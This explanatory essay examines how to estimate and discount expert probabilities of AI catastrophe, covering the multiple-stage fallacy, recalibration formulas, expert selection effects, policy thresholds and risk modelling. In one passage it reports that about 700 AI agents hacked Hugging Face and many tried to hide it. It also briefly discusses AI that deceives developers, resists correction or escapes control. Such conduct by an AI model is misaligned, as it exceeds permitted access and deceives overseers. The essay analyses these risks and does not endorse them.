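In 2025 Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and accused them of overconfidence. He listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimated how likely each one was if the others failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
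| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods solve alignment | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so his estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. He adds about 8 percent for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through misuse.

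Harms answered in 2026 that this was an example of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term Yudkowsky had coined about ten years earlier. A person who divides an event into many stages and gives each a moderate probability will get a tiny overall probability, even if the event is likely.

One of Harms's objections is that the estimates for later stages have to reflect the earlier failures. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 5 percent chance of failing, and if it is hard, each has a 55 percent chance. Averaged over the two cases, each has a 30 percent chance of failing. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that better methods fail too is 51 percent. Using that figure in the table raises the result from 2.6 to 4.4 percent.

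Bentham's Bulldog did say that his probabilities assumed the other ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. Harms doubts that Bentham's Bulldog made this adjustment, because several of his reasons for expecting better methods to work, such as using reinforcement learning to direct an AI's behaviour, were also reasons for expecting ordinary training to work. Those reasons are much weaker if ordinary training has failed.

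Harms also objects to choosing a moderate-sounding figure for each stage. He imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Every figure sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63 percent chance that everyone dies. The same objection applies to the yearly calculation used to argue that we would need a perpetual safety machine, so the fallacy can make an estimate of the risk too high as well as too low.

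Splitting up the event can also help the other side. Harms says that for a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. So either side can make the other's hopes or fears look improbable by dividing them into enough steps.

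The multiplication is still valid, so the product is right if the figures are, but small changes to the figures matter a great deal. Someone who gave the five ways out failure chances of 95, 50, 50, 60 and 90 percent would get 13 percent. Getting 99 percent from the same list would require failure chances averaging about 99.8 percent. The pessimists can answer that a sufficiently capable and hostile AI would block several of the ways out at once, so one argument could justify all the high figures. But they would then need to be very sure of that argument.

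In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done. According to Gioino, Soares said this gave him hope because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument and, as far as anyone knows, caused no lasting harm. That is part of what Bentham's Bulldog expects near misses to do. But people haven't shut down the technology, and Bentham's Bulldog told Harms he had in mind something more like an AI's first murder. Warnings can therefore come before a catastrophe, but it's unclear whether they will be enough to prevent one.

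Harms thinks that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5 percent, assuming someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. He suggests that Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6 percent, may be more confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. A probability of 2.6 percent means odds of about 37 to 1 against doom, which is a strong claim on a subject with no precedent, but it is less extreme than 99 percent, or 99 to 1 in favor. It is also close to the median of 5 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and above the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament.

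Harms concedes that it is fair to criticise Yudkowsky for being overconfident. He adds that reading one short book shouldn't make a non-expert as pessimistic as its authors, whose confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. He reads the book as arguing that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. That is a fair account of what a short book can do, but it leaves readers without the reasons for moving from "quite likely" to "almost certain". Many other researchers have also looked for solutions without success, and most of them don't put the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

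### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Ben Garfinkel wrote his 2022 review because he thought people were giving Yudkowsky's near certainty too much weight. He listed predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and described them as "cherry-picked". These are the main ones:

- In an essay he last updated in 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010.
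- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power having a few key insights and building an AI that quickly improved itself and transformed the world.
- In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.

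The first two clearly failed. The third hasn't strictly resolved, but huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to progress in AI, which fits Hanson's side of the argument better. But Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. The fourth depends on whether one shares Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments.

Journalists sometimes make the first prediction sound worse than it was. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, writes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the passage Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gives that date as his guess for when the technology would arrive. He thought people were then virtually certain to misuse it deliberately unless superintelligence came first. The date was wrong, but the claim about misuse remains untested because the technology never came. His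 current view also combines a prediction of when a technology will arrive with a claim about what will happen if it does, and the failed date is better evidence against his timing than against that claim.

Ngo thought the review was unfair. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's critics have no comparable failures because they made no big claims, and that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. He also saw much stronger evidence in how far people concerned about AI had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Others objected that a list of failures couldn't show how reliable Yudkowsky was overall. This objection is reasonable, because even a very good forecaster who made hundreds of predictions would get enough of them wrong to fill such a list.

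Garfinkel later accepted some of this. He wrote that he should either have defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or presented the examples simply as some evidence, and that he should have explained how he chose them. But he still thought they suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He argued that the nanotechnology case was especially relevant because Yudkowsky had helped found an organisation and spent years of his life acting on that belief, so it was more than a careless remark by a young man.

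Garfinkel also said that being early to an idea doesn't make someone reliable. The first person to take an idea seriously may have had better judgment than everyone else, or may have become confident before the evidence justified it. Yudkowsky was right early on that AI would become extremely important, which is why Aaronson gives his opinion more weight. That success supports Yudkowsky's judgment about what AI will be able to do more than it supports the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which no event has tested.

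Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, but thought the exact numbers mattered less than whether he had identified the right dangers. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed that the numbers mattered less. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was 99.99 percent. If that were right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would make a lasting difference in only one of 10,000 possible futures, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50 percent, it would make a difference in half of them, so pandemic prevention would be 5,000 times as valuable to someone dividing money between it and AI safety.

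## How far to discount an expert's probability of AI catastrophe

People who say "99 percent" about other subjects are wrong far more than one time in a hundred, so it seems sensible to lower an expert's 99 percent estimate of AI catastrophe before acting on it. A simple recalibration formula can do this, but the adjusted estimate depends on choices that evidence from quizzes and forecasting tournaments can't settle for AI.

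### What other people's records would do to 99 percent

A common method multiplies the log odds of the stated probability by a number, b:

corrected log odds = b × stated log odds

If b is 1, the estimate stays the same, and if b is 0, every estimate becomes 50 percent. To correct for overconfidence, b must be between 0 and 1.

One stated probability and its hit rate are enough to work out a value of b. In the 1977 experiment on causes of death, people were right 73 percent of the time when they were about 99 percent sure. The log odds are 4.6 for 99 percent and 1.0 for 73 percent, so b is 1.0/4.6, or about 0.22. The table adds the officials from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* and the volunteers of the Good Judgment Project, using Friedman's reading of their calibration curves. The last two columns are illustrations of the formula, not estimates of the risk from AI. (Friedman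 gives the hit rate for the officials' 90 percent answers as 57 percent in one place and 58 in another. The table uses 58, and 57 would change little.)

| Source of the hit rate | Stated | True | b | 99% becomes | 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 experiment | 99% | 73% | 0.22 | 73% | 18% |
| National security officials | 90% | 58% | 0.147 | 66% | 27% |
| Good Judgment Project | 95% | 85% | 0.59 | 94% | 1.7% |

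The corrected odds of catastrophe range from about 2 to 1 to about 15 to 1, depending on whose record we use. Even within one study, b depends on which answers we use. Statements that the officials rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, which gives a b of 0.34 and lowers 99 percent to 83 percent rather than 66. Moore and colleagues found that Good Judgment Project forecasts made with 95 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time, not 85, which gives a b of 0.75 and lowers 99 percent to 97.

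*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) uses a formula with a second number that moves all the log odds up or down by the same amount. This helps with people like the officials, who tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they saw. In log odds, a line through the officials' results at 10 and 90 percent has a slope of 0.24 and a downward shift of 0.22, which turns 99 percent into 71 percent. Guthrie and Franck estimate both numbers from a forecaster's whole record of predictions and outcomes, and nobody has such a record for predictions of AI catastrophe.

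A strong correction also removes most of the disagreement between experts. With the officials' b of 0.147, LeCun's 0.01 percent becomes 21 percent and Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent becomes 79 percent. Estimates corrected this strongly might be well calibrated but of little use, like a forecast that gives the average chance of rain every day.

### The trouble with 50 percent

The correction pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, which creates a worse problem. It makes the pessimists less certain, but it also raises a sceptic's 0.1 percent to 18 or 27 percent, as the last column of the first table shows.

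Moving estimates toward 50 percent makes sense for a quiz question with two options, where someone who knows nothing should say 50 percent, but it gives absurd results for rare events. If someone gives each of six causes of human extinction a 0.1 percent chance of being the one that ends humanity, a b of 0.22 raises each to 18 percent, for an impossible total of 108 percent. The result also depends on the time period used. An independent risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to 9.5 percent over a century. Correcting the century's figure gives 38 percent, but correcting each year's figure gives 18 percent a year, which makes extinction within the century practically certain.

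The obvious remedy is to pull estimates towards a base rate instead. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain why with the weather in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 percent of days. A forecast of 40 percent there is bolder than one of 30 percent, although it is closer to 50. The formula becomes

corrected log odds = base log odds + b × (stated log odds − base log odds)

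This requires choosing a base rate and a value for b. The next table shows the result for a stated 99 percent, again only as an illustration.

| Base rate | Corrected with b = 0.22 | Corrected with b = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 94% |
| 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% | 7% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 47% |

With a base rate of 1 percent, a sceptic's 0.1 percent rises only to between 0.3 and 0.6 percent, which is much more reasonable, but the pessimist's 99 percent can become almost any probability. To choose the base rate, we'd have to know how likely an AI catastrophe was before hearing the expert's opinion, and that is a large part of what the experts disagree about. A sceptic will start from the many technologies that didn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong starting point for an AI more capable than people.

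The correction is also meant for one person's estimate, and a group's average may instead need to be made more extreme. But Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share much of their information, their average should sometimes be moved towards the base rate. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same systems, so there is no strong case for making their median more extreme.

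### The case for ignoring the numbers

Some critics think correcting these estimates is a waste of time because the original numbers contain too little information. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic all fail for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done that before, but it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial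 revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to work out whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Counting the deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

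The estimated risk depends greatly on the choice of reference class. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which suggests a 0.01 percent chance of extinction per century. But the Neanderthals and all the other human species that shared the planet with a more capable one have died out. Each comparison has some merit, but neither is close enough to the case of AI to settle the matter.

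The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

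The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is not a reason to trust her estimate of a rare event, even if we ignore how different AI is from elections. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the first forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent likely to have the better Brier score.

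That number is so large mainly because only one question in a hundred is about a risk below 1 percent. A test of only rare events could expose a serious exaggeration much sooner. Someone who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million would probably look wrong after about 300 independent questions. But doing well on 300 questions about lightning or plane crashes would be weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

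The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) adds that no outcome could correct a P(doom) of 30 percent. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown his mistake. Someone with a bad P(doom) also loses nothing, unlike a bookmaker who sets bad odds.

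The essay also uses the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that people who treat probability as a degree of belief can't escape the problem of reference classes, because they too have to decide what kind of event they are judging. Someone who thinks of AI as a new technology may start from a low probability, while someone who thinks of it as a new kind of intelligence may start from a high one, and there is no rule for deciding which is right.

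Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe in public policy. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it. But they argue that a government that forbids people to publish their AI models owes them an explanation, and that citing experts' estimate of 10 percent is not enough unless the experts can explain how they arrived at it.

### Why people still want a number

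Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He begins with a team of engineers who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and conclude that it's unlikely. Everyone accepts that this conclusion is meaningful. But a space agency might act differently if the chance is 5 percent than if it is 25 percent, so the team should say which it means. Giving a number is clearer than saying "unlikely" and doesn't require a claim to special knowledge.

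Alexander also thinks a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it. The right probability of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and it is also 50 percent for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. A listener who wants to know how much someone knows can ask. Alexander agrees that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about a Mars landing or a president's impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

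He is right that a number can express an opinion better than a word, but this doesn't make the opinion reliable. His best evidence comes from forecasters whose 17 percent predictions come true about 17 percent of the time, but they earned that record on questions that were soon settled. He also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. This has the same flaw as pulling every estimate towards 50 percent, because someone who knew nothing could just as well divide the future into extinction by AI, extinction by something else and survival, and say a third.

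Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about one-off events in principle. They disagree mainly about what a government should do with numbers this weak.

The critics' main difficulty is that a government has to decide anyway. A homeowner who refuses to pay $500 a year to insure a $500,000 house against burning down acts as if the yearly chance of a fire were below about one in a thousand, even if she has never thought about it. Similarly, a government that decides against a precaution acts as if the risk were too low to justify it, and nobody can challenge that assumption unless the government states it.

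We can't always infer how likely someone thinks a disaster is from their refusal to take a precaution, though. The homeowner may be short of money, and a government may think a measure violates people's rights even if it would do more good than harm on average. Narayanan and Kapoor make the second kind of argument when they say that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is about who has to prove their case, so someone could accept it and still think the risk was high.

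Discounting an expert's estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only reasons forecasters might overestimate it. They explain that people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those are the estimates that need justifying. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

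The Cosmos Institute answers that institutions often act without a probability estimate. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can pay for several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and decide in advance which observed harms will trigger a stronger response. This is good advice for choosing among precautions, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on AI and on pandemics, and that depends partly on how likely it thinks each disaster is.

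*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that published probabilities also make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. But the 2022 tournament showed that a forecaster can be right about AI's abilities without being right about catastrophe.

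### Who becomes an expert, and who gets quoted

Even if every expert is honest, the experts we hear from aren't a random sample of the people who have considered the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes published estimates too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, so they can easily imagine it changing the world for the worse. People who work on AI safety have usually chosen the subject because they are worried, and they spend their days with others who are. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, where people share that worry.

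An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. A thousand people read the arguments that AI is dangerous. A hundred of them put the risk at 30 percent, and the other 900 put it at 1 percent. If 80 of the worried people and 18 of the others take jobs in AI safety, a survey of the field would give a median of 30 percent and an average of about 25 percent, compared with an average of 3.9 percent among everyone who read the arguments.

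The 3.9 percent estimate isn't necessarily the better one. The people who took the jobs have since spent years on the subject and may know something the others don't. If so, their opinions should have changed as they learned it, and we could ask what changed them. The evidence on this isn't encouraging, since four months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the dangers gave the same median as everyone else, so the choice of career can't explain all the concern.

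Selection can also make estimates too low. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is less likely to take or keep a job building it. So although the people who remain at AI companies know the most about the latest systems, they may be less worried than those who considered working there.

Journalists then choose whom to quote, and extreme opinions make better stories. Suppose 100 experts have seen the same evidence, which justifies an estimate of 5 percent. Their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, so a typical expert's odds are too high or too low by a factor of up to four or five. The highest of the 100 estimates will then usually be near 70 percent and the lowest near 0.1 percent. The difference between these two is entirely due to error, but a reporter who quotes both experts will seem to have found a deep disagreement.

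For this reason, an estimate that we hear about because it is extreme deserves a larger discount than the same estimate from an expert picked at random. This applies equally to the lowest estimates.

Experts can also benefit from the forecasts they give. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high P(doom) has become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment to the cause. An alarming forecast can also attract readers and donations, while a reassuring one can help a company avoid regulation or spare a researcher from having to explain why she works on something dangerous. An executive who warns that his product might end the world may be sincere, but he is also telling investors that it is very powerful.

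We can't measure any of these motives well enough to turn them into a value of b. It is better to respond to them by examining an expert's arguments, and by giving extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, than by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts if they had to trust either, because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in earlier research. The tournament's early results don't support this for AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off on AI progress.

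### When the discount changes the decision

Whether it matters if an expert's number is too high depends on what we would do differently. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

p > C / (r × L)

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, C is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. In the next table, the loss is 1,000 trillion dollars, and a government can add each measure to the ones above it. All the figures are invented.

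| Measure | Extra cost (trillions) | Share of the original risk it removes | Worth adding if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and better security | $0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Strict licensing | $7.5 | 25% | 3% |
| A long halt to development | $400 | 50% | 80% |

If the government lowers its estimate from 99 to 70 percent, the halt is no longer worth its cost of 400 trillion dollars, because the expected loss it would prevent falls from 495 trillion to 350 trillion. Monitoring and licensing are still well worth their costs. If the estimate falls from 5 to 1 percent, licensing is no longer worth its cost of 7.5 trillion dollars, because the expected loss it would prevent falls from 12.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion. Monitoring is still worth much more than it costs at 1 percent.

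Neither discount would change which policies are worthwhile if the government cared ten times as much about the loss, perhaps because extinction would also prevent future generations from living. The thresholds would fall to 0.01, 0.3 and 8 percent. The halt would then be worthwhile at 99 and 70 percent but not at 5 or 1 percent, and licensing would be worthwhile at all four probabilities.

If the loss is infinite, the thresholds fall to zero and any precaution seems justified, however small the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything we give up by believing. The calculation then no longer depends on the expert's number, so adjusting that number for poor calibration doesn't change the result.

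Lowering a probability from 99 to 70 percent takes much more evidence than lowering it from 5 to 1, since it divides the odds by 42 instead of 5. But it has less effect on the value of most precautions, because it cuts the expected loss by less than a third, while going from 5 to 1 cuts it by four-fifths. So for deciding how much to spend on safety, knowing whether the experts who say 5 percent should have said 1 matters more than knowing whether those who say 99 should have said 70.

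The opposite is true of anything useful only if there is no AI catastrophe, such as saving for retirement. The chance of enjoying the money rises from 1 to 30 percent in the first case, but only from 95 to 99 percent in the second.

Near certainty can also justify desperate measures. Suppose a plan would eliminate the danger from AI but had an 80 percent chance of causing an equally bad disaster, such as a world war. Someone who was 99 percent sure of an AI catastrophe should support the plan, while someone who was 70 percent sure should oppose it. Overconfidence in very high probabilities is therefore most dangerous when people are considering a very harmful or risky response.

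These calculations require the risk without the precaution, but experts who publish a P(doom) usually give the risk they expect after people have taken whatever precautions they will take. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gives the example of an asteroid. If we are sure to divert any large one, the chance that one kills us is about zero, but that is no reason to decide against diverting them. Likewise, an expert might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent because she expects strict licensing, but at 20 percent without it. A government would be wrong to cite her 5 percent as a reason to drop licensing.

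An expert may also be unsure of her own number. She might think there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is only 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. Her average is then 5.1 percent, far above the figure she thinks most likely. In his contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that such averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, and thinks the actual risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

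For a decision that can't wait, the average is still the right number to use, because it weights each possibility by its probability. But the expert's full answer is more useful than the average alone, because it shows that finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable, since the government in the table would do almost nothing at 0.1 percent and would want strict licensing at 50 percent.

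### Estimates with parts that people can check

A single P(doom) combines many judgments, so when two experts disagree, it's hard to see why. Researchers are trying to replace P(doom) with models that break a disaster into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages. Researchers choose scenarios, divide each into quantities they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. Then they pick indicators such as test scores, estimate how much risk AI would add at each level of those indicators, and combine the results.

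A model of cyberattack damage can multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In an invented example, if 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $10 million of damage, the total is $100 million a year. If experts think a new AI system will double the chance of success, the model predicts $200 million. If the damage then stays at $100 million, investigators can look for the step that was wrong.

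Where data are missing, the team asks experts, following the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method in which the experts discuss their first estimates before making new ones in private. Murray and his colleagues ask for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to find the range of possible totals.

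Researchers have used the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science, but those uses don't show how accurate it is for AI. Team discussion improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project but failed to bring the two sides closer in the 2022 tournament. The ranges are a particular worry because experts nearly always make them too narrow, and a model that combines many of them could produce a total that looks precise but is far off.

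Murray and his colleagues say their method has been validated through extensive use on cyberattacks. That use shows that people can apply the method, but not that its estimates are accurate. The researchers acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to test such models against. They mention biological weapons as a partial exception, because the absence of recent attacks limits how high the risk can have been.

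*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar doubts from a workshop with 22 experts. Insurers can test a flood model against flood records, but AI risk models describe catastrophes that haven't happened and that the models are meant to help prevent. Small changes in uncertain inputs can also greatly change the models' results.

Two of the problems with AI risk models tend to make their totals too low. A model covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, so many current estimates may be lower limits on the risk. Most models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI system that is good at one step will probably be good at the others, so a complete attack is more likely to succeed than these models estimate.

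Few people understand both AI and a particular danger, such as biological weapons, so some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates sometimes agree closely with those of human experts, but the human estimates are unverified too. Jackson and her colleagues also think that asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are may be circular.

Loss of control is harder to model than cybercrime. Researchers can test whether an AI system deceives its developers or resists correction, and whether it behaves the same way in use as in tests. The results could raise or lower the probabilities assigned to the early steps of an estimate. The last step, whether a superintelligence that escaped control would kill everyone, would still depend on judgment. Two people who agreed on every measured step could still give estimates of 1 percent and 99 percent, but they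 would know which step they disagreed about.

Jackson and her colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions instead of looking for one best model. Two models may give very different estimates of a risk's size, yet the same precaution may reduce the risk most in both. That would help a government decide what to do first. It wouldn't be enough to justify a very costly measure such as a long halt, or to declare a system safe, because those decisions depend on how large the risk is.
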